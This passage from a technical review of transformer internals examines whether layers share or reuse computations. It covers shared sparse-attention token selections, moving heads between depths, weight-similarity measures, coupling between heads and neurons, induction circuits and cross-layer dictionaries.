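Without retraining, the loss grows quickly with distance and depends heavily on which layers keep their indexers. General reasoning scores fell much less, from 74.6 to 70.0 in the worst case, probably because those tasks involve less searching through long texts.

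High similarity was a poor guide to which layers can share token selections. Bai and colleagues chose which indexers to keep by minimizing how much reuse changed the other layers' attention outputs. On three of the benchmarks, the resulting model averaged 49.8, compared with 50.7 for keeping evenly spaced indexers and 54.0 for the original model. They suggest that a reused selection can miss a few critical tokens, whose absence barely affects the layer's output but causes errors that accumulate in later layers.

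Retraining nearly eliminated the loss. It trains each remaining indexer to predict the average attention of all the layers it serves, while those layers adapt to the tokens they receive. The retrained result therefore shows that several layers can learn to use one selection. The version without retraining is a better test of whether the layers already attended to the same tokens.

Zan and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion in a model with 28 attention sublayers, two in each of its 14 blocks. Adjacent sublayers shared 57.4% of their most-attended tokens, but the tokens selected by one sublayer received 93.2% of its neighbour's attention weight, because most of the tokens they didn't share had little weight. The worst matches became noticeably worse when sublayers were more than four apart, which is only two blocks in this model.

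In a test that required finding one line in a text of 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell to 70% when pairs of sublayers shared a selection of tokens without retraining. With retraining, accuracy was 96% for pairs and 82% for groups of four. Doubling the number of selected tokens did not restore accuracy for groups of four on long texts, so selecting too few tokens was not the only cause of the loss.

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LatentIndex*, measured how much of each head's attention the selected tokens capture, as a percentage of what the best selection of the same size would capture for that head. In DeepSeek-V3.2, at 128,000 tokens, the selected tokens captured 90.0% when every layer made its own selection, 85.1% when groups of four layers shared a selection and 82.1% when groups of eight did. Within the groups of four, the next layer already lost at least about 6 percentage points.

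In their alternative, all four layers search one compressed record of the tokens, calculated from the first layer's states, but each layer reads it in its own way and makes its own selection. This reduced the average loss for the three later layers from 6.7 percentage points to 1.8. Nearby layers can evidently use much the same stored information, as one would expect if it persists in the residual stream, but they select partly different things from it.

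### Sharing in deployed models

Developers have nevertheless put shared selections into large models. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 records of model releases and describes reuse between layers as an emerging trend. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 uses a version called IndexShare, in which one indexer serves four sparse-attention layers. According to Z.ai's project page, *GLM 5*, this cuts the calculations per token by a factor of 2.9 when the context is a million tokens long. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* describes the model's 78 layers as following a pattern in which one layer makes a selection and the next three reuse it. The dashboard lists the same scheme for the later GLM-5.3, based on GLM-5.2's documentation. Z.ai introduced the sharing partway through training, so the layers had time to adapt.

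These models share only part of an attention pattern. Raschka's pseudocode for GLM-5.2 shows that each layer receives the same list of positions but calculates a new attention output from it, so two layers that share a list can weight its tokens quite differently. LongCat-2.0, which Meituan built with Zan and colleagues' method, shares each selection between only two consecutive attention sublayers.

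DeepSeek shares token selections between more distant layers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer model in which some layers select tokens from newly stored keys and values, some make a new selection from keys and values stored by an earlier layer, and the rest reuse both the stored keys and values and an earlier selection. LMSYS (2026) counts eight layers that make selections. Layer 20 also produces a shortlist of up to 16,384 positions, and all later selections must come from it. It therefore limits which parts of a long text layers nearly 20 layers higher can attend to. But every layer has its own queries and its own keys and values for recent tokens, and DeepSeek trained the model with sparse attention from the start. The design is evidence that distant layers can work within a common shortlist, but it doesn't show that they would choose the same tokens independently.

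*Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) proposes a variant in which each layer attends to the tokens that an earlier layer selected, while its own indexer selects tokens for a later layer. This speeds up the model because the indexer can score tokens while the layer does its other work. The variant also relies on similarity between nearby layers, usually between one selecting layer and the next.

### Moving a head to another depth

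If an attention head's function does not depend on its depth, the head should still work when moved to another layer. Druzhinin (2026) tested this in *Path-Conditioned Attention Mobility* using SegFormer-B5, an image transformer that he had trained to separate people from the background. In a stage of the model with 40 layers and 200 heads, he compared removing each head with moving it, weights unchanged, to the layer directly above or below.

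Moving a head was better than removing it in 181 of 390 cases, slightly less than half. When removing the head caused damage above a modest threshold, moving it was better in 38 of 42 cases. However, the differences were tiny in absolute terms, and a newly initialised head sometimes did as well as the moved one.

The results are better evidence that neighbouring layers receive similar inputs than that they contain duplicate heads. A moved head can work only if the new layer's input still contains the information it needs, which would be explained by that information persisting in the residual stream. If removing a head does damage, the remaining heads, including those in neighbouring layers, don't fully replace it. The heads that benefited most clearly from being moved were therefore the least likely to have a copy nearby.

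Moving a head also required more than its own weights. In this architecture, each layer normalises and spatially compresses its input before calculating keys and values. The model normally scores about 0.96 for overlap between predicted and true regions, but the score fell by 0.023 when Druzhinin made moved heads use the new layer's preprocessing instead of their original layer's. In a separate test on 24 heads, retraining only the moved head improved on the unmodified model in one case, while retraining it together with the MLP just before it did so in all 24.

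Druzhinin gathered 120 heads from 40 depths into 20, moving none by more than four layers. He kept the original preprocessing and retrained the model briefly. The model did not perform measurably worse than a control that received the same retraining. Gathering the heads into 10 depths lowered the score by about 0.001. He tested only one task and one architecture, and had repeatedly looked at the evaluation images during development, so the result needs replication elsewhere. He did not test moves over long distances, so the result doesn't support them.

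### Habits that every layer has

Some of the similarity between patterns has little to do with the text's content. Because attention weights must sum to one, a head must assign weight even when no token is useful, and in language models much of that weight goes to the first few tokens. Many heads also attend mostly to recent tokens. In the model Zan and colleagues studied, the first tokens and a window of recent ones received about 83% of attention on average.

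Such habits can make heads with different functions look almost identical. Suppose two heads each put 95% of their attention on the first token and the other 5% on completely different words. Their Jensen-Shannon divergence is only 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035, which is lower than for most pairs of layers in Mu and colleagues' study. If those few words determine what the heads contribute, the divergence doesn't reflect how much their functions differ.

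The same problem affects Zan and colleagues' 93.2%. A fixed rule that always chose the first tokens and the recent window would already capture about 83% of the attention without information from a neighbouring sublayer. If the neighbour's selection includes all those tokens, it captures only about 60% of the remaining attention. Their 57.4% overlap is also less impressive than it looks. They measured it over the last quarter of 8,192-token texts, where random selections of 2,048 tokens, the number their models use, would overlap by 25 to 33%.

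Bai and colleagues used much longer texts, so chance overlap is negligible, but layers could still overlap partly because they all select recent tokens. If every selection of 2,048 tokens included the most recent 1,024, any two layers would overlap by at least 50%. Early and late layers overlap by 40% or less, so not every layer in this model follows such a rule. Layers 17 to 30, where the agreement between more distant layers appears, could still follow it.

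Bhojanapalli and colleagues' comparison with a model trained on random data doesn't rule out generic attention patterns either, because a model can learn those from ordinary text too. For neighbouring layers, the evidence for similar patterns includes matched heads and the small loss in performance from some forms of reuse. For distant layers in large language models, the evidence consists of averages over heads and selections made for whole layers, neither of which identifies two particular heads that attend to the same thing. A better test would leave out the first and most recent tokens, match heads on one set of texts and compare them on another. Even a match that held up would show only where the heads attend, so researchers identify types such as induction heads (covered in the section on circuits) partly by what they copy.

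## What the weights show about distant layers

Unlike attention patterns and internal states, weights don't change with the input text. If two layers have similar weights, that is evidence of functional reuse. Weights can also help show whether one layer writes to the residual stream directions that the other reads, which would be evidence of communication rather than reuse.

Similarity between two layers' weights does not imply that the later layer reads the earlier one's output, or vice versa. Suppose layer 5 reads only direction A of the residual stream and writes only to direction B. An exact copy at layer 20 also reads only A, so it reads nothing that layer 5 writes. A layer that reads B and writes to C reads all of layer 5's output, although the two layers' weights have nothing in common.

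### Matching neurons across layers

Two layers can have similar activations even if their weights are unrelated. For example, if two layers multiply the same states by different large random matrices, each matrix roughly preserves the dot products between the states. CKA compares only these dot products, so it would rate the two outputs as nearly identical. In a transformer, different layers receive overlapping inputs, which similarly raises the CKA between their outputs.

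CKA can also fail to distinguish between different weight matrices when it is applied to the weights themselves. The columns of an orthogonal matrix all have length one and are at right angles to each other, so the table of dot products that CKA uses is the identity matrix. Any two orthogonal matrices of the same size therefore get the same score, however much they differ. Min and Wang argue that this matters because trained weight matrices can remain partly orthogonal.

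Their own index, DOCS (for "distribution of cosine similarity"), matches individual neurons instead. Let X₁, …, Xₘ be the input weights of the m neurons in one layer's MLP, and Y₁, …, Yₘ those in another's. The method first calculates the cosine between every pair:

Cⱼₖ = XⱼᵀYₖ / (‖Xⱼ‖ ‖Yₖ‖)

For each neuron in one layer, it keeps the largest absolute cosine with any neuron in the other, sⱼ = maxₖ |Cⱼₖ|. It then fits a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for the largest of many random values, to these m best matches and records where the distribution peaks. Starting from X gives a peak at u(X), starting from Y gives one at u(Y), and the index is their average:

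DOCS = (u(X) + u(Y)) / 2

The order of the neurons doesn't affect the score. Identical layers score 1, and unrelated layers score slightly above 0. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons per layer, each with 4,096 input weights, and for random vectors of that size the best of 14,336 matches typically has a cosine of about 0.06. Min and Wang compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that every weight matrix scored above 0.7, so layers that start as exact copies remain easy to recognise after fine-tuning.

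Within a single model, neighbouring layers have the most similar weights, and similarity falls with distance. In Min and Wang's clearest example, the "up" matrix of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (one of two input matrices in each MLP), layers 7 to 12 form a cluster with similarity scores about twice as high as elsewhere. The matrices that calculate attention values form two clusters in each of four models. The first is in the middle, around layer 10 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 19 in two Gemma 2 models. The second, which is sometimes weaker, covers the last layers. Llama 3.1 70B has several clusters.

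If two distant layers were near-copies, the similarity matrix would show a bright spot far from its diagonal. Min and Wang report that similarity generally declines with distance, except that the first and last layers are more alike than this trend would predict. They suggest that both layers are closely connected to the token embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens. If so, the two layers may share a format rather than an operation. The evidence is also limited because each model has only one such pair.

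DOCS is better at detecting copies of whole layers than copies of small parts. The peak of the distribution reflects the typical neuron, so it would barely move if 100 of the 14,336 neurons had exact copies in a distant layer. Yet 100 neurons might be enough for some narrow operation. The index also compares only one matrix at a time, and two layers could match in the patterns they detect but not in what they write in response, or the reverse. Because the index uses absolute cosines, it counts two neurons that read exactly opposite directions as a perfect match, although they would usually respond to different inputs.

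### Why neighbouring layers align

Neighbouring layers may have similar weights because of the way training works, whether or not the layers need to do similar things. Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026) examined this in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* using the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components. Each component maps one input direction to one output direction, with a strength called its singular value. The strongest component gives the matrix's main input and output directions.

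They measured how closely these main directions match in adjacent layers, which they call geometric continuity. The table shows the average absolute cosine between adjacent layers in Llama 3.1 8B, for the side of each matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. Random directions would average about 0.01.

| Matrix | Side compared | Average cosine between adjacent layers |
|---|---|---|
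| Attention query | input | 0.82 |
| Attention key | input | 0.77 |
| Attention value | input | 0.14 |
| Attention output | output | 0.89 |
| MLP gate | input | 0.80 |
| MLP up | input | 0.63 |
| MLP down | output | 0.74 |

On the side of each weight matrix that doesn't connect to the residual stream, directions show little continuity across layers. This is hard to interpret because those directions are combinations of neurons or of a head's internal coordinates, and each layer's neuron order and coordinate rotation are arbitrary.

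The low figure for the value matrix suggests that neighbouring layers differ more in what they copy than in how they determine where to attend. This fits Mu and colleagues' view that layers with similar attention patterns still play different roles. However, a model can move a transformation from the value matrix to the output matrix without changing what a head does. Multiplying the two matrices removes this ambiguity, and Jeong and colleagues found that the product had moderately consistent input directions and highly consistent output directions.

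We can infer little about layers 5 and 20 from these averages. If the main direction turned a new way at every layer, an average cosine of 0.82 between neighbours would fall to 0.82¹⁵, or about 0.05, after 15 layers. The actual directions change more smoothly. For the attention output matrix, they progress in a nearly straight line from the first layer to the last, so the most distant layers should differ most.

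To find out where continuity comes from, Jeong and colleagues trained 16-layer networks without attention to recognise handwritten digits. Each layer added its output to a running vector, as in a transformer. Even before the first weight update, the main directions of the gradients in adjacent layers matched closely, with a cosine of 0.95. The corresponding cosine for the weights rose from 0.04 to 0.96 over training.

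A residual connection produces this match because it passes the error signal back almost unchanged. If fₗ is the function that layer l adds to the running vector hₗ, the gradient of the loss L obeys

∂L/∂hₗ = ∂L/∂hₗ₊₁ (I + ∂fₗ/∂hₗ)

Because of the identity matrix I, layer l gets much the same signal as the layer above. Without the residual connections, the match between gradients fell to 0.05–0.07 and the match between weights to 0.05–0.38, depending on the activation function.

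Residual connections alone were not enough to make adjacent layers' weights match. Without the nonlinear activation function, adjacent layers still received similar gradients (0.93), but the final match between their weights was only 0.22. In a version with very small initial weights, the match reached 0.99 after one pass through the data, then fell to about 0.18 as each layer's directions rotated independently. Ordinary activation functions act on each coordinate separately, which prevents the layers from rotating freely. With a nonlinear function that depended only on a vector's length and so allowed rotation, the match was still only 0.23.

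In a small eight-layer transformer, removing the MLP's activation function reduced the match between adjacent gate matrices from 0.66 to 0.37. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only about 3%, so the model did not need closely aligned gate matrices to predict text almost as well. This was a single training run, but it supports the idea that some of the similarity between neighbouring layers is a by-product of learning.

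*Common Origins, Divergent Destinations* tracked the alignment of adjacent layers through training in six language models from four families. In all six, neighbouring MLPs aligned early in training, beginning near the output and spreading back towards the input. Pythia and BLOOM, which use the GELU activation function, kept this alignment, while OLMo-2 and TinyLlama, which use SwiGLU, gradually lost it. A SwiGLU MLP computes two projections of its input, passes one of them, the gate, through a nonlinear function, and then multiplies the two together.

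The study attributes the difference to the activation function, which is plausible, but the families also differ in other ways, including how they normalise the stream, which affected alignment in Jeong and colleagues' experiments. Llama 3.1 8B also uses SwiGLU, yet its gate matrices are well aligned. The two results may be compatible, because the Llama result concerns individual matrices and the study's result concerns the main directions of the MLP's whole transformation. Either way, the alignment is between adjacent layers, so it isn't evidence of copies in distant layers.

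### Writing where another layer reads

Communication requires a different comparison, based on the virtual weights described earlier. These are the product RW of a later component's input matrix R (the reader) and an earlier component's output matrix W (the writer). Dividing the size of RW by the sizes of the two matrices gives

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the same measure of size as in CKA. For attention heads, this is the composition score of Elhage and colleagues. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, extends it to neurons and to the matrices that handle input and output tokens, and calls it the coupling coefficient.

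The singular value decomposition shows what C measures. Let pₖ be the share of the reader's total squared weight on its k-th input direction, qₗ the share of the writer's on its l-th output direction, and θₖₗ the angle between these directions. Then

C² = Σₖ Σₗ pₖ qₗ cos² θₖₗ

The shares on each side sum to one, so C² is a weighted average of squared cosines. It is high only when the reader is most sensitive to the directions the writer contributes to most.

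This formula also gives the chance level. If one component's directions are random in a d-dimensional stream, each squared cosine averages 1/d, because the squared cosines between a random direction and d perpendicular axes must sum to one. Since the weights pₖqₗ also sum to one,

E[C²] = 1/d

In GPT-2 Small, with its 768 dimensions, the chance level of C is about 0.036. If a writer and a reader each put a tenth of their squared weight on one shared direction and are otherwise unrelated, C² is about 0.1 × 0.1 plus roughly 0.001 from chance overlap. C is then about 0.105, nearly three times the chance level.

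The coefficient measures selectivity rather than how much information gets through. If a writer and a reader both use all 768 directions equally, C is exactly at chance, even though the reader receives everything.

### Narrow channels between heads

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tested the composition score on heads in GPT-2 Small that earlier work had shown to interact. On a prompt such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", a head in layer 3 helps detect that a name has occurred twice. Heads in layers 7 and 8 then use this information to stop a head in layer 9 from copying the repeated name, so the model answers "Mary".

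The known pairs did not reliably score higher than random ones. This could happen because a match in a single direction barely changes the score. Each head can write along 64 directions and read along 64. Suppose one head's write direction perfectly matches one of the other's read directions, the rest match only at random, and all have equal weight. The perfect match adds only 1/64², or about 0.0002, to C², which raises C from 0.036 to 0.039. Testing the matching write direction on its own gives a C² of 1/64 and a C of 0.125.

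Merullo and colleagues split each writing head into its singular components and scored the components separately. One component of a head in layer 8 scored about five standard deviations above that head's average. Two components carried most of the communication from the layer 3 head to the heads that block copying, one of which is four layers later, in layer 7.

They then edited the weights to check whether the model used these channels. Removing the highest-scoring component from a single blocking head generally reduced the layer 9 head's preference for the correct name by 7 to 14%, although for one head it had little effect. In another experiment, they replaced a blocking head's output with a point along its channel. The direction in which they moved that point determined whether the model avoided the first name or the second, whatever the names were. Components outside the channels had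 no such effect.

The researchers found the channels in the weights and then changed the model's behaviour by intervening on them, which is good evidence that non-adjacent layers communicate. The heads at either end do different jobs, so this isn't evidence of reuse. Not all heads communicate through such narrow channels. Using the same method, the researchers found no comparable channel from a head that records the previous token to an induction head, which helps the model continue a repeated sequence.

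### A map of the links between heads

Wang calculated coupling coefficients for every eligible pair of components in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In the trained models, 70 to 89% of head pairs were more than two standard deviations from chance, compared with about 5% in untrained ones. Some pairs matched more closely than chance and others less closely, so many heads write to directions that particular later heads barely read from. During the training of two Pythia models, most of the strong couplings appeared within the first thousand steps, and most of the below-chance couplings developed later.

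Because so many pairs were far from chance, Wang needed a stricter standard for calling two heads linked. He compared each pair only with other pairs of the same type and the same distance apart, and selected the outliers so that at most about 5% should be false discoveries. This left 717 linked pairs out of 9,504 in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 144 heads.

The median distance between linked heads is five layers, compared with four for all eligible pairs. About 6% of pairs one to five layers apart are linked, compared with about 12% of pairs seven or more layers apart. More than a third of the links span at least seven layers.

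These figures don't show that coupling gets stronger with distance. If most neighbouring heads are strongly coupled, few will stand out, while a single strong coupling between distant layers may stand out easily. Measured against chance, much of the strong coupling is fairly local. Heads in layers 2 to 6 tend to write to directions that heads in the next one to three layers read. But this measure also shows some clearly long-range coupling. Heads in layer 0 are mostly weakly coupled to heads in layers 1 to 7 and strongly coupled to those in layers 10 and 11.

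Wang also used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the linked heads into communities. It found five, each spanning at least eight of the 12 layers. Communities of this size would span many layers by chance. The smallest has 19 heads, and 19 heads chosen at random would come from about ten layers on average. Links are also only moderately concentrated within the communities, and random networks of similar size and density can reach similar levels. Still, the communities were fairly stable when Wang reran the algorithm, and they do not simply separate early layers from late ones.

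Ablating one of these communities provides stronger evidence. It has 30 heads and contains all five of the model's strongest induction heads, although the algorithm used no information about what any head does. Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much better it predicted the copy than the original. He then ablated the community by replacing each head's output with its average, which removed 94.7% of the model's advantage on the copy. Ablating random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%.

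The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%, and the other 25 heads for 72.9%. These figures add up to more than 100%, as they would if the advantage depended on both groups working together. Backup heads are another possible explanation, and results from the larger models make it more plausible. In GPT-2 Medium, ablating the five strongest induction heads removed only 4.7% of the advantage, while ablating the rest of the community removed 75.4%. The five heads are in layers 7, 9, 11, 12 and 18, so heads that behave similarly do occur in layers that are far apart. The map compares what one head writes with what another reads, so it doesn't show whether these heads have similar weights.

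The results were less clear in some other models. In GPT-Neo, ablating random sets of as many heads as the community removed 63.5% of the advantage, and ablating sets that also had the same number of heads in each layer removed 97.1%. We can therefore learn little about that model from ablating its community. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of the 1,024 heads, too many for a fully separate control set with the same number in each layer. Ablating a set of the same size from outside the community removed only 2.9% of the advantage, compared with 97.1% for the community.

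Ablating a group of heads also doesn't test the links between them. The result shows that the 30 heads together matter for copying, but some of their effect could come through other components or from heads contributing separately to the output. Merullo and colleagues' edits test these links more directly because they remove a particular channel while leaving most of the head intact.

In another experiment, Wang looked for directions used throughout the model. He added up the couplings of all heads, took the ten directions with the highest totals, and chose the two most closely associated with token position. Removing these two directions from the stream at every layer eliminated 82 to 96% of the copying advantage in six models, but it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats. Even the smallest increase cuts the geometric mean probability of the correct token to about a quarter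 of its previous value. The directions are evidently important at many depths, but they are not specific to copying.

### Links between neurons

Each MLP neuron reads one direction of the residual stream and writes one, so the coupling between two neurons is the absolute cosine between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. Essentially none of the 623 million eligible pairs in GPT-2 Small would be expected to exceed 0.23 by chance, but Wang found 78,861 that did, including 2,066 above 0.5. On ordinary text, the activations of the pairs above 0.5 had a median correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

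Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, asked how many earlier components a neuron actually depends on. Before its nonlinear function, a neuron's value is a sum of contributions from everything earlier layers have written. Leaving out the neuron's bias, this is

z = (1/Z) Σₛ cₛ ⟨w, uₛ⟩

where w is the neuron's vector of input weights, uₛ is the direction that component s writes, cₛ is how strongly it is active and Z is the normalisation applied to the stream. A component matters if its direction matches the neuron's input weights and its activity varies from token to token. Knittel and Pfister therefore ranked components by

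⟨w, uₛ⟩² Var(cₛ/Z)

One experiment, on four sizes of GPT-2 and on Qwen2.5-0.5B, kept the highest-scoring components for each neuron and replaced all other contributions with their averages. With 10% of the components, the neurons' values stayed strongly correlated with the originals. In most layers, 5% was still enough to predict accurately when a neuron would be active. In three of the GPT-2 models, ranking components by the weights alone worked almost as well as ranking them by the full score.

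A "sparse" subset can still be large. A neuron in the top layer of GPT-2 XL has about 378,000 neurons and attention dimensions before it, so 10% is nearly 38,000, though the researchers point out that only a small fraction of these are active on any given token. Keeping a small subset also shows that the subset is sufficient, not that the neuron needs every component in it.

The neuron then received most of its useful input through the selected connections, but small errors in every neuron could still add up. To test this, Knittel and Pfister restricted all MLPs at once. Perplexity barely changed under moderate restrictions, such as keeping 75% of each neuron's inputs. When neurons kept less than about 5 to 25% of their inputs, depending on the model, choosing inputs separately for each neuron was not much better than keeping the same highly variable components for all neurons.

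The selected components came disproportionately from the layers just below the neuron. Some layers, particularly in the upper half of the GPT-2 models, contributed to a wider range of later layers. These results suggest a smaller role for long-range connections than Wang's map does, but the two are compatible. Knittel and Pfister rank all of a neuron's inputs together, so nearby layers can dominate, while Wang looks for pairs that are unusual for their distance. Heads may also communicate over longer distances than neurons do.

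### What weights can miss

The weights of standard models therefore provide clearer evidence of communication between distant layers than of duplicated parameters. But the lack of similar weights is only weak evidence against distant layers reusing computations, because very different weights can implement the same function. Models deepened by copying layers are a special case, covered in a later section.

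If two separately trained networks have learned much the same function in different coordinates, aligning those coordinates should allow a gradual move from one set of weights to the other without a large loss in performance. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that reordering the neurons is often not enough, because transformers have further symmetries. Performance can still deteriorate along the path unless the alignment takes these into account.

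Two layers of the same model share one residual stream, which limits how much their coordinates can differ. But they may still use different directions in it, as Xu and colleagues' separate maps for each layer showed. If two layers read a person's name along perpendicular directions, DOCS would treat the corresponding neurons as unrelated, even if both layers carried out the same lookup. A fairer comparison of weights would first translate between the layers' coordinates, as the definition of functional reuse does.

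The coupling coefficient can also give false positives, identifying channels that the model never uses. In Wang's words, the map shows "potential connectivity, not traffic". An earlier head may write to exactly the direction that a later head reads, but only on texts where the later head attends to other tokens. An intervening layer may also cancel the signal. Conversely, a weakly coupled writer may have a large effect if it is very active. Finding out which channels carry information requires running the model and intervening on the components involved.

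## Circuits and features that span several layers

The best-understood circuit in language models continues repeated text. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, this circuit makes "Sally" a likely next word. Its parts are in different layers, so it is a clear case of communication between layers. Large models also contain several versions of its last step at different depths, which makes it a plausible case of functional reuse.

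### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two attention heads. The "previous-token head" attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that earlier token forward. In the phrase "Aunt Sally", it stores at "Sally" the information that the previous token was "Aunt". When "Aunt" appears again, an "induction head" in a later layer attends to "Sally", because the information stored there matches the current token, and copies "Sally" towards the output. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that the model has never seen together.

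One layer isn't enough for this. Before any attention has taken place, the residual stream at "Sally" contains nothing about "Aunt", so a head in the first layer can't find the match. Olsson and colleagues found that one-layer models never form induction heads. They then changed the architecture so that a head's key at position j became a mixture of the keys at that position and the one before:

σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

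Training sets α, and σ keeps the mixing proportion between 0 and 1. With this change, even one-layer models became much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens. The architecture can therefore supply the information that the previous-token head normally writes, which fits the view that this head's role is to pass on one piece of information.

The evidence for reuse comes from induction heads at different depths of the same model. Olsson and colleagues define these heads by their behaviour on random tokens that repeat. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching) and raise that token's probability (copying). They describe three such heads in a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters:

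- A head at layer 7 scores 0.85 for prefix matching and also helps with translation, attending to the word in another language that should come next.
- A head at layer 21 scores 0.75 and copies text literally.
- A third head scores 0.94 and also matches patterns. After "January bird", it attends mainly to an earlier line such as "April fish", which has the same structure. The paper's text places this head at layer 26, but its list of scores places it at layer 8.

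On repeated random text, heads 14 layers apart attend in much the same way, but their outputs are less alike. The copying score is 0.89 for the head at layer 21 and only 0.20 for the translation head at layer 7. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process the translation head's output further. If so, a simple mapping between the two outputs might still show that the heads apply the same function, but the scores don't test this.

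They also suggest that induction heads may copy literally when their inputs are plain tokens and behave more abstractly when their inputs are the results of earlier layers. Heads at layers 7 and 21 could then apply the same operation to different inputs, which would be a case of functional reuse.

Suppose a single previous-token head at layer 2 serves the induction heads at layers 7 and 21. Its output then has to persist in the residual stream until layer 21. The link from layer 2 to each induction head is communication. Only the relation between the two induction heads could be reuse, and neither needs the other's output. This arrangement is hypothetical for the 40-layer model because Olsson and colleagues identified its induction heads by their behavior and did not trace their inputs. The strongest induction heads in Wang's map of GPT-2 Medium are also far apart in depth.

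### Four heads where three would do

A chain of such lookups lets researchers compare the number of heads a model uses with the number it needs. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, trained small transformers on a task that resembles "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?". The model receives pairs such as CD, BC and AB, followed by A, and has to follow the chain from A to B to C to D.

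The paper proves a lower bound on the number of layers. Each position starts with two pieces of information, its token and its place in the sequence. It can attend only to positions with which it already shares a piece, and at best it collects everything they hold. After t layers a position therefore holds at most 3ᵗ + 1 pieces. For a chain of D steps it needs 2D + 1, so

t ≥ log₃(2D)

For three steps the bound is two layers, but it ignores practical limits such as the rule that tokens can attend only to earlier ones. Three layers with one head each are enough. In one working arrangement, the first head links the tokens in each pair, as a previous-token head does. The second head makes each position look up the pair that begins with its own token, so the final A retrieves B and the C in "BC" retrieves D. The third head looks up the pair that begins with B and finds both C and D there. The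 second and third heads follow much the same rule, so even this short solution performs a similar operation at two depths.

Muşat trained three transformers, each with 12 layers and one head per layer, on the three-step task. Most heads did nothing useful. All three models relied on four heads, and in one of them the heads at layers 7 and 11 could have been combined into one. Ablations support this account. Replacing every head's attention with an idealised version kept the error below 0.05, while disabling a path that seemed useful usually raised it to between 0.17 and 0.89.

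If one head can replace two, neither computation requires the other's result, so the task did not require the four-layer gap between them. But the two heads may perform different computations that happen to fit into one layer, so the result is evidence of an inefficient solution and only weak evidence of duplication. The circuits in the three models were also very different, apart from the head that links the pairs, so training evidently finds one of many workable arrangements.

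In a 24-layer model trained on four-step chains, heads at layers 14 and 21 formed an induction circuit. Heads at layers 22, 23 and 24 then emerged one after another, each retrieving a further token. Muşat describes the later heads as reusing the earlier ones, but they reuse the earlier heads' output, which this report calls communication. Between layers 14 and 21, that communication spans seven layers. Two-hop questions, covered in a later section, raise the same issue in language models.

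### How dictionaries handle repetition

MLPs are harder to interpret than attention heads. Models represent more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition, so most features involve many neurons and most neurons contribute to many features. Researchers therefore train a separate network to approximate each internal state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, called a dictionary. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the state at one layer this way, while a transcoder uses the same approach to predict an MLP's output from its input.

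When each layer has its own dictionary, the same feature tends to appear in the dictionaries of several consecutive layers. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two features persist through five layers and combine to form a third, which is present in the last three. Separate autoencoders would list 2 × 5 + 3 = 13 features, although there are only three. Most of the arrows in the resulting diagram would connect a feature to itself at the next layer.

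Those duplicates come from persistence. Duplicates in transcoders are more interesting, because a transcoder describes what an MLP does. If the transcoders for layers 5 and 20 both contain a feature for Copenhagen, both MLPs probably respond to Copenhagen, though their outputs may differ. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes such duplicates as "conceptually, the same underlying computation". This is plausible in some cases, but it assumes functional reuse, which would have to be tested.

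A crosscoder is a single dictionary that reads from and writes to many layers. A feature counts as the same at two layers if it is active on the same inputs, even if its direction has changed. In an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that a crosscoder did considerably better than separate autoencoders with the same total number of features, so much of what the layers contain is redundant. Most features were strongest at one layer and weaker above and below it, often fading gradually. Their directions also drifted with depth, even where the features remained strong. The researchers suggest that MLPs change the direction of many features but otherwise pass them on unchanged. The MLPs would then be doing more than leaving a feature in place, but they would not be repeating the computation that first produced it.

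Crosscoders can make features look more widely shared than they are. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, blanked out one layer of the crosscoder's input at a time and measured how much each feature's activation changed. If dₗ is the change from blanking layer l, their measure is

Σₗ dₗ / maxₗ dₗ

With eight layers, the measure ranges from 1, if a feature depends on only one layer, to 8, if it depends on all of them equally. The average was above 7 when calculated from how strongly features write to each layer, but about 2 when calculated from which layers they actually depend on.

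The researchers then trained a version that links the weights for different layers and randomly hides some layers during training, which penalises features that depend on only one layer. This roughly doubled the average dependence on multiple layers. It also produced 3 to 13 times as many features with a coherent meaning, such as US states, so the extra sharing is probably real. Still, the measured amount of sharing depends partly on how researchers train the dictionary.

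### Cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. If fₖ lists the feature activations at layer k, the predicted output of the MLP at layer l is

m̂ₗ = D₀→ₗ f₀ + D₁→ₗ f₁ + … + Dₗ→ₗ fₗ

where Dₖ→ₗ contains what the features of layer k write at layer l. Researchers can use these predictions in place of the MLPs and trace how features lead to an answer.

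The resulting diagrams are simpler. In an 18-layer model, the average path from input to output had length 2.3, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and leaves Copenhagen's country blank, the per-layer version showed a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced all of them to features at layer 1.

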